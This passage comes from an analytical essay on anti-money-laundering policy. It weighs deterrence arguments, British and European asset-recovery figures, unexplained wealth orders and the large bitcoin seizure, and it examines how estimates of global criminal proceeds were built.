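Another objection, which a reader put to Moneyness, is that offenders pay the fee to other criminals. Ferwerda concedes in a footnote that the fee may tempt people to become launderers. A trafficker loses the same amount whoever receives the fee, so the deterrent is no weaker. But the recipient matters when adding up the benefits to society, because a fee paid by a trafficker to a launderer leaves criminals as a group no poorer. For this reason Levi and Reuter would prefer to push offenders towards methods that make them pay more tax and lower fees to launderers. They also expect that jailing a few hundred launderers would do little to reduce the number of people able to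 do the work, and that the higher fees might attract replacements.

### Evidence, accomplices and lost capital

Defenders also say the rules make punishment more likely. Bank reports can point to suspects and assets, and Levi and Reuter explain that prosecutors can use the laundering offence to put pressure on people who handle the money, some of whom may give information about the main offenders in return for a lighter sentence. Even if the number of convictions does not rise, the rules may reduce what the state spends to get them, because banks and their customers pay for much of the work.

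Lawyers, accountants and bankers may be easier to deter than traffickers. They can lose their careers as well as their liberty, so Levi and Reuter think a modest risk of punishment may deter many of them. Banks may also refuse customers or payments. In a reply to a reader, Moneyness claims that big banks repel billions of dollars of criminal money every day, but gives no source for the figure. Refusing the money can prevent the crime that produced it only if offenders expect the refusal and have no good alternative.

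These benefits are smaller where offenders launder their own money, because there is then no launderer to turn against them.

Confiscation may prevent more crime than the amount confiscated suggests. In *Targeting the Profits of Illicit Drug Trafficking through Proceeds of Crime Action*, McFadden, O'Flaherty and colleagues (2014) call the sum collected "a poor measure" of confiscation's value. They estimate that every dollar taken from Australian drug traffickers disrupts $11.90 of future trafficking. Their index multiplies the revenue traffickers earn per dollar of costs by the share of revenue they reinvest. A longer-range version squares the result to account for a second round of reinvestment.

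On that estimate, confiscating 1% of drug earnings would disrupt trafficking worth about 12% of those earnings. But the index measures what the money could have financed, not an observed fall in drug sales. Much of the trade will continue if traffickers can borrow or draw on savings, or if a rival takes over their customers.

### Why low seizures fit both success and failure

Suppose offenders in one country earn $100 million a year and the authorities seize $1 million. In a second, otherwise identical country, AML rules deter half of all profit-making crime, so offenders earn $50 million and the authorities seize $500,000. Both countries intercept 1% of criminal earnings, but the second seizes less money because its rules prevent crime.

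Judge and Kashyap are therefore right that a good deterrent leaves little to capture, which can explain why the amount seized is small. But deterrence can't explain why authorities seize such a small share of a very large sum. If the rules prevented nearly all profitable crime, criminal income would be small, yet Europol calculated its rate using criminal income of €110 billion a year. If that figure is right, a great deal of crime goes undeterred. Defenders of the rules can still argue that there would be more crime without them, but they need evidence other than seizures to show that crimes were prevented.

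The fees launderers charge cannot show on their own whether the rules prevent crime. Levi and Reuter point out that arresting launderers should raise the price of laundering, while undercover operations against their customers should lower it by reducing demand, and both could reduce crime. Estimates of crime are too rough to help much. The official figure for American drug sales in 2000 was $70 billion, but Levi and Reuter consider anything from $35 billion to $105 billion equally plausible. They doubt that anyone could reliably detect even a 25% fall over five years.

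Moneyness accepts that proving the benefits is probably impossible. Ferwerda's 2018 table of costs and benefits for an imaginary EU country of 10 million people lists crimes prevented as "unknown". The costs that could be estimated came to about €44 million a year, while confiscations due to the rules came to less than €0.5 million. To make up the difference, the rules would have to prevent harm worth about €4.40 per resident each year. Half of the €44 million comes from a single Dutch estimate of what businesses spent in 2007, so the amount needed may not be as small as it looks. Pol's figure of $300 billion for worldwide compliance works out at nearly $40 a person.

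## The case that governments could seize more but give it low priority

The amount of criminal money a state seizes depends partly on how many people it pays to look for it and what their agency stands to lose if a case goes wrong. If effort matters a lot, a 1% interception rate reflects government priorities more than criminals' skill. Taylor, who writes for a British campaign group, makes this argument about Britain, where the sums recovered have been rising, in *Increasing asset recovery shows investment in tackling dirty money pays off* (2026). The fullest version of the case is Spotlight on Corruption's *Targeting the Untouchables* (2025).

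These campaigners think the laws are mostly good enough but agencies seldom use the strongest ones, whereas Pol suspects that the core of the policy is wrong. If the campaigners are right, agencies are passing up cases they could win, and the amount they seize should rise if they pursue those cases.

### Why agencies prefer easy cases

British agencies can go through either of two courts to take property without a conviction. A magistrates' court can freeze a bank account if there are reasonable grounds to suspect that the money came from crime or will be used in it. The agency need not warn the account holder, and Spotlight on Corruption notes that the agency's evidence is often little more than a suspicious activity report from the bank. To take a house, an agency has to go to the High Court, where cases can last for years and the agency may have to pay the owner's legal costs if it loses.

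Agencies have mostly targeted money in accounts. In the seven years to March 2025 they froze £1.1 billion of it, and £326 million was eventually forfeited. Civil recovery orders in the High Court brought in only £132.8 million over nine years, and £53.9 million of that came from a single case. By late 2025 the Serious Fraud Office had spent eight years trying to recover two London flats and a Surrey mansion. It alleges that Gulnara Karimova, the daughter of a former president of Uzbekistan, bought them with bribes.

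Trying to seize a rich defendant's money can be expensive, even when it is in a bank account, and this gives agencies a reason to avoid wealthy opponents. The law firm Corker Binning says it acted for two Russian nationals when London's Metropolitan Police tried to forfeit about £13 million from their accounts. The police withdrew after seeing the defence evidence and agreed to pay a substantial sum in costs. But the police may have been wrong about the money, in which case more effort would not have helped.

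The scheme that lets agencies keep part of what they recover may strengthen their preference for small cases. Over many years, Barclays had set aside money from accounts it suspected of receiving the proceeds of fraud. In 2022 the National Crime Agency (NCA) persuaded the High Court to hand over the £53.9 million that nobody had explained or claimed. Victims received £4 million, and the NCA's share of the rest was £23.33 million. Budget rules required the NCA to spend its share within a single year, but it spent only £8.32 million, and the other £15.01 million went to the Treasury. Under such a rule, an agency can more easily use the money from a steady flow of small forfeitures than from one large case.

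Taylor adds that recoveries rose by 20% in 2025/26 while the amount passed back to law enforcement rose by only 3%. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because agencies receive the last two quarterly payments of their shares in the following financial year, according to the Home Office's *Summary of latest statistics* (2026). Some of the benefit of a good year should therefore appear a year later.

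Even the British government's planned increase in enforcement is small compared with the money criminals make. The Home Office's *Hundreds of new officers to hunt down dirty money networks* (2026) announced what the government calls a major crackdown, a strategy published on 15 September that will put 500 more officers into police forces, the NCA and the Crown Prosecution Service. The economic crime levy, a charge on businesses that AML rules cover, will provide £500 million over three years, or about £167 million a year. Taylor cites new research that puts the proceeds of crime in England and Wales at no less than £21.9 billion a year, so the new funding amounts to less than a penny for every pound that criminals make.

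### Countries that tried harder

Italy has gone furthest in confiscating criminal property. Since 1982 its courts have been able to take property from suspected mafiosi, even without a conviction, if its value is out of proportion to their lawful income and they cannot show where it came from. The Italian Parliament's figures, cited earlier, imply confiscations of about €1.2 billion a year up to 2010, or roughly 0.075% of Italy's GDP. Europol's estimate for the EU, which left out the highest national figure, was 0.009%. Italy's banks work under the same EU rules as those of its neighbours, so differences in detection can hardly explain why Italy's share was about eight times as high.

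This may be partly because Mafia families put much of their wealth into land and local companies, which are easier to find than a fraudster's cryptocurrency. Much of the seized property had also been acquired long before, and a country that started seizing today would soon use up such a backlog.

Ireland created its Criminal Assets Bureau in 1996, after criminals murdered the journalist Veronica Guerin. The Bureau puts police, tax and social welfare officers in one office, and it can either ask a court to take property or tax the income behind it. Its staff work only on asset cases, so they don't have to divide their time between these and burglaries or assaults. But Ireland is small enough that one or two cases can determine the total seized in a year, so the Bureau is more useful as a model of organisation than as evidence of how high a seizure rate can go.

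Dutch prosecutors seized a record €433 million in criminal assets in 2025, up from nearly €410 million in 2024 and more than €360 million in 2023 (NL Times, *Dutch Public Prosecution Service seized record €433 million in criminal assets*, 2026). It was the fourth yearly rise in a row. The prosecutors said they were concentrating more on cases where organised crime and legitimate business are closely intertwined. The amount of cryptocurrency seized in the Netherlands fell from €46.9 million to €18.3 million, so it did not contribute to the rise.

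The €433 million is just under 0.04% of Dutch GDP, about twice the share that Europol estimated EU countries were freezing a decade earlier. If Dutch criminals earn 0.9% of GDP, as Europol assumed for the EU, prosecutors are seizing about 4% of their income. That is a clear improvement on 2%, but the figure is for seizures, not final confiscations. The service now manages €2.9 billion in seized money and goods, nearly seven years' worth at the current pace, which suggests that cases take a long time to finish.

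### The revival of unexplained wealth orders

Parliament created unexplained wealth orders in 2017 for the rich suspects whom agencies had been leaving alone. The High Court can order someone to explain how they paid for a property. If they fail to explain without a reasonable excuse, the law presumes that the property came from crime, and an agency can rely on this presumption when it applies for a civil recovery order. Ben Wallace, then the security minister, gave the example of a foreign politician on a small salary who owns a London townhouse worth millions.

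The British government expected agencies to bring about 20 unexplained wealth order cases a year, but they brought far fewer. Spotlight on Corruption estimates that the orders helped to recover £43.1 million between early 2018 and late 2025, equal to 2.3% of what British agencies recovered by all methods in the seven years to March 2025. One suspected reason for the low number of cases was the risk of having to pay the other side's legal costs, which Parliament limited in 2022. The Home Office's *Unexplained wealth orders annual report 2024 to 2025* (2026) describes the 2022 reforms as an attempt to make agencies more confident in using the orders.

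The Home Office's *Proceeds of crime recovered* (2026) records what looks like a dramatic response:

| Measure | 2024/25 | 2025/26 |
|---|---|---|
| Assets investigated under unexplained wealth orders | £1.8m | £451.5m |
| Assets under interim freezing orders | £0 | £431.7m |
| Assets under property freezing orders | £52.2m | £182.7m |
| Money collected under civil recovery orders | £7.5m | £38.5m |

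(An interim freezing order can accompany an unexplained wealth order. A property freezing order is available in any civil recovery investigation.)

The official total understates the increase in High Court freezing. Britain's published figure of £1.1 billion in assets frozen in 2025/26 consists of £677.0 million restrained in criminal cases and £376.4 million frozen under the magistrates' powers, so it leaves out the two kinds of High Court order in the table. Taylor seems to have missed this when describing £590.3 million of suspected corruption money as more than half of the £1.1 billion. Agencies froze £526.1 million of that money by civil routes, which is more than the £376.4 million that makes up the entire civil part of the total.

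Taylor credits the revival to cost protection, but that protection had been in law since 2022, and agencies still investigated only £1.8 million in 2024/25. Cost protection may have removed an obstacle without being enough to start new cases. Spotlight on Corruption thinks it probably encouraged the NCA to act quickly against Binghai Su, a fugitive from a money laundering investigation in Singapore. In December 2024 the auction house Christie's sold the dinosaur skeletons that became part of the case, and by April 2025 the NCA had an unexplained wealth order and a freezing order.

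Events abroad also mattered. After protesters ousted Sheikh Hasina's government in Bangladesh in August 2024, its successor asked Britain to help find money that members of the old elite had allegedly taken out of the country. The NCA reportedly froze London properties worth almost £90 million in May 2025 and more than 300 other British properties, worth around £185 million, in June. If the Home Office counts both freezes as corruption cases, they account for just over half of the £526.1 million. British officials chose to act on the request, but Hasina's own government would have been very unlikely to make it.

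The number of orders somewhat supports the view that agencies had been too cautious. The security minister told Parliament that agencies applied for five in the 2024–25 reporting year and that the High Court granted them all (Jarvis 2026, *Tuesday 24th February 2026*). An agency that wins every application is probably bringing only its safest cases. It may well have other cases that it would win less often but that would still be worth the expense.

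Recoveries so far are much smaller than the sums frozen. In *Unexplained Wealth Orders*, a parliamentary answer of April 2026, Jarvis said that two of the five orders had led to recoveries. One was a house that sold for £1.1 million, and the other was a settlement with Su. According to the Home Office's *International asset recovery* (2026), British agencies used civil routes to freeze about £537 million in suspected proceeds of grand corruption between April 2020 and March 2025, and recovered about £57 million by the same routes. If recoveries were the same proportion, roughly a tenth, of the £526.1 million frozen in 2025/26, they would come to about £56 million.

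Agencies can shorten the wait by settling. Su gave up three dinosaur skeletons, Chinese artworks and nine London flats, but will receive 25% of the sale proceeds, perhaps £7 million. Zamira Hajiyeva, whose husband went to prison for defrauding the Azerbaijani bank he chaired, settled after six years of litigation. She admitted no liability and will keep 30% of the proceeds from a London house and a golf club. Government guidance allows an agency to accept a reduced sum if it is reasonable given the chance of winning and the cost of pursuing the case, and if the deal would not damage public confidence.

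In November 2026 two more people with links to the Singapore case agreed to surrender £55m of British assets, more than all civil recovery orders brought in during 2025/26. The National Crime Agency announced this as a success in *Two more suspected international money launderers lose £55m to the NCA*. In *Quick wins, lost scrutiny* (2026), Spotlight on Corruption objected that such deals reduce scrutiny. An agency that wants to raise its interception rate still has good reason to settle, because doing so frees staff to start another case. But no court then decides where the money came from, and the next suspect learns that a share of it may be negotiable.

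Other agencies now use similar methods. On 23 October 2026 the Crown Prosecution Service obtained a High Court order freezing about £50 million belonging to two Britons without convictions. *Lyxyacht och åtta bilar frysta* (Colliander, 2026) reports that the two must show they acquired the wealth lawfully or risk losing a yacht, eight cars and property in four countries.

### 61,000 bitcoin

One British seizure is larger than all of these combined. Zhimin Qian took money from about 128,000 investors in a fraud in China, then brought the proceeds to Britain as bitcoin. Her associate Jian Wen, a former takeaway worker, tried to buy three London properties for a total of £40.5 million. The authorities discovered the scheme through questions about where the money came from, and they seized more than 61,000 bitcoin. A jury convicted Wen of money laundering in March 2024, and Qian pleaded guilty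 in September 2025.

The coins were first estimated to be worth over £2 billion and are now worth more than £5 billion, mainly because the price of bitcoin rose. At the current rate of £345.3 million a year, Britain would take over 14 years to recover that much. In ordinary cases, agencies seized or froze £76.2 million of cryptoassets in 2025/26 and converted £15.7 million into money, according to the Home Office's *Annexes* (2026).

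Nobody yet knows who will get the coins. About 16,000 people, fewer than 13% of the victims, had registered claims in the English proceedings by June 2026, and Caixin's *1.6万名中国受害者英国追索 6万枚比特币案资产处置有进展* (2026) reports that some had registered twice. On 12 October the High Court ruled that Chinese law decides whether victims are entitled to a share. Law360's *Chinese Law To Govern Fraud Victims' £5B Bitcoin Claim* describes the ruling as improving Britain's chances of keeping the money. But Chinese prosecutors are asking a court in Tianjin to confiscate the same coins. A notice of 13 October gave investors six months to apply to join that case, according to EconoTimes' *Tianjin Court Accepts Petition Seeking Confiscation of 61,896 Bitcoin (BTC) in Britain* (2026).

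If Britain kept all the coins, its recoveries for that year would equal more than a fifth of annual criminal proceeds, compared with 1.6% now, and would then fall back. If the coins went to the victims or to China, the British rate might barely change, even though Qian would have lost the same amount. The case shows that specialist investigators can take an enormous sum from an offender who tries to spend it, but it is less clear that more investigators would find many similar cases.

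### How far more effort could raise the rate

An agency is likely to bring its easiest cases first, so each additional officer may recover less than the last. British account freezing shows no sign of this yet. The number of orders rose by 19% in 2025/26, according to the Home Office's *Proceeds of crime denied* (2026), while the average value of orders below £1 million rose from about £52,000 to £54,000. But the new cases may have taken more work, and the statistics do not give the amount recovered per officer.

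Large cases make trends hard to read. British restraint orders reached £1.7 billion in 2021/22, but a single order accounted for £1 billion of that, and the year was otherwise ordinary. Two confiscation orders made up 42% of the amount that courts imposed in 2025/26. Smaller cases are a better guide to effort. The total value of confiscation orders below £1 million rose by 22%, so the overall increase did not come entirely from a few large cases.

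Recovering more of the money that agencies already find would not, on its own, greatly raise the rate. If Britain eventually recovered all of the £1.1 billion that it restrained, seized or froze in 2025/26, leaving aside the High Court orders, the total would be just under 5% of £21.9 billion. To reach 10%, agencies would have to find twice as much and recover all of it.

Seizing a larger share of criminal money would not necessarily reduce crime either. The economist R. T. Naylor has long criticised the assumption that taking offenders' profits removes their motive or their working capital. Taylor reports that offenders put roughly a third of their profits back into crime, so seizures have some chance of disrupting it. But an offender who loses money may cut personal spending first, and even if recoveries doubled, offenders would still keep about 97% of their income.

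Some frozen money should also go back to its owners. In one case the NCA froze £15 million belonging to the family of an Azerbaijani politician, but the judge let it take only £5.6 million because he did not accept its case on the rest. An agency could easily freeze more by acting on weaker suspicions, but it would also freeze more innocent people's money. *Alex Davidson instructed in successful account freezing order challenge* (Baker, 2026) describes a company whose accounts the authorities froze partly because more than £1 million had passed through them in a few months. The court set aside all three freezing orders after the company supplied more information. The company also recovered its legal costs, which Baker calls exceptional, so other owners who win presumably have to pay their own.

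## How much criminal money there is, and whether the estimates can be trusted

British agencies restrained, seized or froze £1.1 billion in 2025/26. That is about 5% of criminal proceeds if those total £21.9 billion a year, but only about 1% of the £100 billion or more that the NCA thinks criminals launder through Britain. Both the £21.9 billion and the £100 billion are estimates by the British state.

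The economist Peter Reuter has long been the leading sceptic about such figures. He took the phrase "mythical numbers" from Max Singer, who in 1971 examined a common claim that heroin addicts in New York City stole property worth $2 billion to $5 billion a year. Singer added up everything addicts could plausibly have stolen and got about a tenth as much. Reuter later argued that such numbers last because many people gain from a high figure and hardly anyone gains from an accurate one.

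Reuter and Edwin Truman reviewed the methods for measuring laundering in 2004. In a passage that UNODC quotes, Reuter concluded that the methods give no more than "an indicative order of magnitude". In 2018 he, Michael Levi and the sociologist Terence Halliday asked whether anyone could evaluate the AML system without better data, and found little serious effort to evaluate it. If estimates of the total amount of criminal money are that weak, critics can't use a low interception rate to prove that the system has failed, and defenders can't show that crime has fallen. Reuter did accept that the figures could confirm that laundering is big enough to deserve a policy.

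### How researchers count hidden money

The most direct method is to estimate what people spend on each illegal good and add up the results. Stephen Pudney and colleagues put British spending on illegal drugs in 2003/04 at £5.3 billion, give or take £1.3 billion. They were much less sure of the quantities. Their estimate for crack cocaine was 15.6 tonnes, give or take 13.3.

Adding up markets can count the same money more than once. UNODC estimated that drug users worldwide paid $322 billion in 2003. The wholesale value of those drugs was $94 billion, and the producers received $13 billion. Adding all three gives $429 billion, although users paid only $322 billion.

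For crimes with victims, researchers can multiply the number of offences by the average loss. John Walker, a consultant who later helped to prepare UNODC's study, did this for Australia. He estimated the proceeds of fraud at A$6.7 billion to A$13.8 billion in 1998, but at no more than A$3.5 billion in an update for 2003. Mainly because of that change, his estimate of all criminal proceeds fell from 2.8% of GDP to 1.5%. An interception rate based on his figures could have nearly doubled without any change in policing.

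Other methods infer hidden activity from national accounts and monetary statistics. One uses the "errors and omissions" in a country's balance of payments, which is the mismatch between recorded flows of money in and out. Some of that mismatch may be criminal money, but some is bad bookkeeping. Another method looks for more cash in circulation than lawful business seems to need. With this method, Vito Tanzi, an IMF economist, suggested that the American drug trade used about $5 billion in cash in 1984, whereas an estimate based on drug sales was $97 billion for 1990. The cash method also can't distinguish drug money from undeclared wages, or from dollars that foreigners hoard because they distrust their own currency.

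Friedrich Schneider, an Austrian economist, treats the amount of criminal money as an unseen variable. His statistical model links its supposed causes, such as illegal drug selling, to its supposed effects, such as demand for cash. He used it to estimate a figure of $1.7 trillion for organised crime worldwide in 2006. Researchers can apply the method to almost any country, but UNODC objects that the choice of causes and effects looks arbitrary, and that nobody can test whether the unseen variable has anything to do with laundering.

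Launderers can move money abroad by overpaying for goods, so John Zdanowicz looked for abnormal prices in American trade data. He treated the lowest 5% and highest 5% of prices as suspicious. This is plainly a flaw, because a tenth of all trade would then look suspicious even if every invoice were honest.

Gravity models are for working out where criminal money goes. Walker borrowed the idea from Newton: a country attracts more of another country's criminal money if it suits launderers and is close by. In simplified form:

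share of A's money going to B = (attractiveness of B ÷ distance from A to B) ÷ (the sum of the same ratio for every destination)

Suppose criminals send $100 million out of country A. Country B has an attractiveness of 6 and a distance of 2, and dividing the first by the second gives 3. Country C has an attractiveness of 4 and a distance of 4, which gives 1. The money is split 3 to 1, so B receives $75 million and C receives $25 million.

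Brigitte Unger, Joras Ferwerda and colleagues adapted Walker's model for the Dutch finance ministry in 2006, and researchers are still developing the approach. *Estimating the Scale of Illicit Financial Flows* (Coll Sol, Cuenda Garcia and colleagues, 2026) combines a gravity model with machine learning.

In the simple version, the $100 million is an input. If the true amount is $200 million, both flows should be twice as large, but the model can't reveal the error. UNODC's gravity model predicted that $26 billion of the $53 billion in cocaine money available for laundering would leave the countries where traffickers made it. The $53 billion was also an input, based on estimates of sales and traffickers' incomes. A gravity model may suggest which countries should worry most, but it is little help in estimating the total amount of criminal money, the denominator of a global interception rate.

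### Where the 2–5% figure came from

The best-known estimate is that money laundering amounts to 2% to 5% of world GDP. Michel Camdessus, then head of the IMF, gave this range at a FATF meeting in Paris on 10 February 1998, saying that it "would probably be a consensus range". He added that the IMF could not guarantee its figures and that FATF surely had better ones. The World Bank traces the range to a 1996 working paper by Tanzi, but UNODC notes that the range has no documented method behind it.

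FATF's own estimate at least had visible arithmetic:

1. Drug users in the United States and Europe spent about $124 billion a year in the late 1980s.
2. Between two-thirds and 70% of that, or $85 billion, was available for laundering.
3. Drugs accounted for a quarter of all laundered money, so the total was $340 billion, or 2% of world GDP.

The third step matters most, and it is an assumption about drugs' share of laundered money. If that share were only a tenth, the same $85 billion would imply a total of $850 billion, or 5% of world GDP. Changing this one assumption can therefore move the estimate from the bottom of Camdessus's range to the top.

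The first step was also doubtful. FATF had estimated American drug sales at $108 billion, almost seven times its $16 billion estimate for Europe. UNODC later estimated $142 billion for North America and $106 billion for Europe.

Between 1996 and 2000 FATF tried to produce a more scientific estimate, with help from the main national and international bodies in the field. Reuter worked on the final study and reported that the attempt had failed, mostly for lack of data. FATF then advised countries to make their own estimates, but few did.

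The 2–5% range is still in use despite all this. *Dirty Money and Policy Gaps* (El Khoury, 2026), a book review in the IMF's magazine, gives it as an estimate of "illicit finance", which can cover more than laundering. Because the range is a share of GDP, the dollar amount rises whenever the world economy grows, even if nobody has counted any more crime.

### How the UN reached $2.1 trillion

For its 2011 study, UNODC collected earlier estimates, expressed them as shares of GDP and averaged them. This put criminal proceeds at 3.6% of world GDP, or about $2.1 trillion in 2009, with a range of 2.3% to 5.5%. The 3.6% is the average of only two results, 3.5% from national studies of six rich countries and 3.6% from a list of global estimates.

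The six countries are hard to compare. The British figure, 1.2% of GDP, covers only a few crimes and leaves out fraud. The Italian figure, 7.7%, relies heavily on SOS Impresa, an association of businesspeople who resist mafia extortion. SOS Impresa's estimate for loan sharking by organised crime fell from €30 billion in its 2007 report to €12.6 billion a year later. UNODC found SOS Impresa's €60 billion estimate for drugs implausible and replaced it with another researcher's €11.4 billion. Even after that correction, including Italy raises the group's average from 2.0% to 2.5%.

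UNODC then multiplied the 2.5% by 1.4, because several researchers had concluded that crime makes up a larger share of poorer economies. The factor came from Raymond Baker, founder of the campaign group Global Financial Integrity. He had estimated cross-border flows of "dirty money", which were mostly commercial, so his ratio is an indirect guide to drug dealing or theft.

The second result also has problems. The list contains fewer than 20 estimates, from 0.9% to 9.5% of GDP, and at least six are Schneider's, one for each year from 2001 to 2006. The 9.5% is an early estimate by Walker, whose later work with Unger gave 3.4%. If each range on the list is counted at its midpoint, dropping the 9.5% lowers the average from 3.6% to about 3.3% of GDP, a difference of nearly $200 billion.

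UNODC remarks on the "surprising convergence" of its different groups of estimates, but this is less surprising given how many assumptions they share. The 95% confidence interval of 2.7% to 4.4% reflects only how much the listed studies' estimates differ, so a mistake they all share would not widen it.

The figure for laundered money, 2.7% of GDP or $1.6 trillion, depends mostly on FATF's old assumption that criminals launder about 70% of what they make. It is also an average that includes Baker's estimate of 3.6%, roughly two-thirds of which is commercial money, such as profits that companies shift between countries to avoid tax. Without Baker's estimate, the average falls to about 2.5%, or $1.4 trillion.

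### What counts as criminal money

Definitions move the total more than any of these details:

| What the estimate covers | Share of world GDP | Amount in 2009 |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-border organised crime | 1.5% | $870 billion |
| All crime except tax evasion | 3.6% | $2.1 trillion |
| All crime including tax evasion, at the average for rich countries | 5.3% | $3.1 trillion |

The first row leaves out crimes that UNODC treated as mainly domestic, including fraud, burglary and extortion. It starts from Global Financial Integrity's figure of $650 billion for 12 illegal trades, half of it from drugs. Most of the difference between $650 billion and $870 billion comes from assuming that these trades grew as fast as the world economy. The third row is probably too low, because it isn't adjusted for poorer countries.

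In some countries, including tax evasion greatly raises the estimate of criminal money. Reuter's estimates for the United States in 2000 are 2.3% of GDP without it and 8.0% with it. There is a case for including it, because evaders profit from a crime. But tax authorities usually recover the money through tax bills and penalties, which confiscation statistics leave out. If the estimate of criminal money includes evaded tax, the amount intercepted should include recovered tax, or the interception rate will be too low.

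The two common figures for the EU also differ in coverage. The €110 billion that Europol used covers drugs, counterfeit goods, illicit tobacco, firearms, stolen cargo and a type of VAT fraud in which traders collect the tax on cross-border sales and disappear. The European Commission's 2021 strategy against organised crime gives €139 billion for 2019, the midpoint of a range from €92 billion to €188 billion. It comes from a study of nine criminal markets, which also included migrant smuggling, environmental crime, cybercrime and organised property crime. The higher figure therefore doesn't show that criminals were earning a quarter more.

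### Three British figures

The Home Office's estimate of £21.9 billion, which Taylor cites, covers only crime in England and Wales. It is roughly 0.9% of the two countries' GDP, about the same share as Europol assumed for the EU. Because the estimate is a minimum, any interception rate calculated from it is a maximum.

The NCA's figure of more than £100 billion covers money that criminals launder in Britain, through Britain or through British companies, wherever they committed the crime. If an official in Asia takes a bribe and hides it behind a company registered in London, the bribe adds to the NCA's total but not to the proceeds of crime in England and Wales. Some of this money may pass through Britain quickly or never enter a British bank account, leaving British agencies with nothing to seize.

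The NCA was also less certain than later quotations suggest. The Home Office's *Economic Crime Plan 2023-2026* repeats the NCA's assessment that criminals were "highly likely" to generate over £12 billion in cash a year in Britain, but gives the NCA's view of the scale of laundering only as a "realistic possibility". British intelligence analysts use the first phrase for a chance of about 80% to 90% and the second for about 40% to 50%. Taylor keeps the weaker phrase when giving the £100 billion figure, but the Home Office's announcement of its new strategy states only that the NCA "estimates" the amount.

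The largest figure comes from the Finance Innovation Lab, a British non-profit, and O’Donoghue (2026), in *£325bn of ‘dirty money’ moves through UK annually, study finds*, gives the breakdown:

| Component | Amount | Origin of the data |
|---|---|---|
| Profits that multinationals move in or out of Britain | £91.9bn | Tax Justice Network |
| Income from wealth held offshore | £109bn | Tax Justice Network |
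| Illegal markets, corruption, exploitation and financing of crime | £124bn | NCA |

The total is three times the official figure, mainly because it includes tax avoidance and offshore wealth. The part that resembles ordinary criminal money is £124 billion, a figure that comes from the NCA. The non-profit argues that the UN definition of illicit financial flows includes artificially shifted profits. That may be a good reason to measure them, but much profit shifting is lawful, so no court could confiscate that money. Including Jersey, the Cayman Islands and other British-linked territories raises the total to more than £788 billion, but money that moves from one of these places to London might then be counted twice.

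British recoveries in 2025/26 were 1.6% of the lowest of these three figures and about 0.1% of the highest.

Estimates of what crime costs add to the confusion. The Home Office's *Economic and social cost of fraud 2023 to 2024* puts the cost of fraud against individuals and businesses in England and Wales at £14.4 billion. That total includes the cost of preventing and responding to fraud, none of which goes to fraudsters.

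A newer global figure comes from Verafin, which sells software for detecting financial crime. In *Illicit Flows are Compounding Faster than the Global Economy*, a post on the company's blog, Castanheiro (2026) writes that illicit activity has reached $4.4 trillion a year after growing by 19.2% annually from 2023 to 2025. This implies about $3.1 trillion in 2023. If the authorities had intercepted the same amount in 2023 and 2025, their interception rate would have fallen by 30%. Criminal income may have grown quickly, but better data or broader coverage could also explain a rise of more than 40% in two years. Reuter's warning about who gains from a high number applies here too, since a high estimate could help Verafin sell its software.

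### Which way the errors push the rate

An estimate that misses criminal income makes the interception rate look too high. The Home Office's minimum and Europol's €110 billion are more likely to be too low than too high, because both are incomplete and fraud in particular often goes unreported. Comparing old estimates with recent recoveries also makes the rate look too high.

The interception rate will be too low if the estimate of criminal money includes lawful profit shifting or foreign money that only passes through a country. Counting criminals' turnover as profit can also make the rate too low. SOS Impresa estimated that Italian organised crime had an income of €135 billion but a profit of €78 billion after salaries, bribes, laundering and other costs. Dividing by income instead of profit would cut the rate by more than 40%.

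The sceptics are right that these errors rule out fine comparisons. The top of UNODC's range for criminal proceeds is more than twice the bottom, and nobody can rank two countries with rates of 1% and 2% unless both rates cover the same crimes.

But the interception rate could be high only if the estimates were wrong by far more than this. The £345.3 million recovered in 2025/26 would be 10% of British criminal proceeds only if those proceeds were about £3.5 billion a year, and drug users alone were spending £5.3 billion two decades earlier. Worldwide, adding Italy's mafia seizures to the UN's count gave about $11 billion. That would be 10% of criminal proceeds only if they totalled $110 billion, and drug users alone were paying roughly three times that total.

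## How much criminal income is spent before it could be seized

Even an exact figure for criminal proceeds would overstate what authorities could seize, because offenders spend much of the money before anyone looks for it. If a drug dealer earns £500 on Friday and spends it all by Monday, the £500 still counts as criminal proceeds, but the dealer has none of it left to freeze. If most criminal income were spent this quickly, seizing 1% of the total might mean seizing a substantial share of what was left.

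### Why most offenders have little to launder

Many offenders have no use for a launderer partly because they earn so little. *Understanding the laundering of organized crime money* (Levi and Soudijn, 2020) cites a 2000 study by the economist Steven Levitt and the sociologist Sudhir Venkatesh, who found that most street-level drug dealers made just above the minimum wage and that most of the lowest-ranking gang members also had legal jobs. In an earlier study of dealers in Washington, DC, Reuter and colleagues found that about two-thirds reported having a lawful job when arrested. Dealers like these probably spend most of their drug money on rent, food and their own drugs.

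Cash also makes it easy to spend money without laundering it. Offenders use it to pay their helpers and buy the next shipment, and nobody asks where it came from. The Dutch criminologist Petrus van Duyne calls this an "aquarium economy", in which criminal money keeps circulating and never enters the legal system. Casinos, nightclubs and brothels take cash too. Levi and Soudijn suggest that some extravagant spending is useful for business, since an expensive car or a front-row seat at a boxing match can show other criminals that the spender is successful and open to offers.

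But Levi and Reuter observe that most crimes for significant gain bring in more than the offenders can spend in cash in the short term. A wholesale cocaine smuggler described by Levi and Soudijn made €3,000 to €5,000 a kilo on a shipment of hundreds of kilos. At €4,000 a kilo, 300 kilos would bring in €1.2 million at once, which would be hard to spend quickly in nightclubs.

Asking offenders about their savings has not worked well, and those with the most savings have the most reason to keep quiet. In 2007 the Matrix Knowledge Group published interviews with 222 drug offenders in British prisons, most of whom had used only simple laundering methods. The researchers suspected that dealers with better methods had been reluctant to volunteer. A Dutch team that repeated the exercise managed to interview only 25 people. An advocacy group of former prisoners refused to help the team, partly because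 its members feared confiscation.

### Houses and companies in Dutch police files

Police files don't rely on volunteers. In *Profitability, Power, or Proximity?*, Kruisbergen, Kleemans and Kouwenberg (2014) examined 150 Dutch investigations of organised crime groups, collected by researchers between 1996 and 2011. They looked for investments in the legal economy, such as houses and companies, whether or not they had been confiscated. Their evidence included tapped phone calls, seized accounts and witness statements. They found property or companies in 124 of the cases, 1,196 items in all.

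R. T. Naylor argued that offenders mostly spend their profits on extravagant living instead of investing them, because an arrest or a dishonest partner can end their business at any moment. Kruisbergen and colleagues found plenty of extravagant spending, but in various cases the offenders earned enough to buy cars, jewellery and holidays and also invest in property and firms.

The median case had five investments and the average was 9.7, but one case had 117. Fraud and laundering cases made up a quarter of the 124 cases but accounted for almost half of the assets. Most offenders had invested in their country of origin or the country where they lived, and they preferred houses and small firms to shares in companies they had no connection to. Such assets should be easier for investigators to find than a portfolio of foreign securities.

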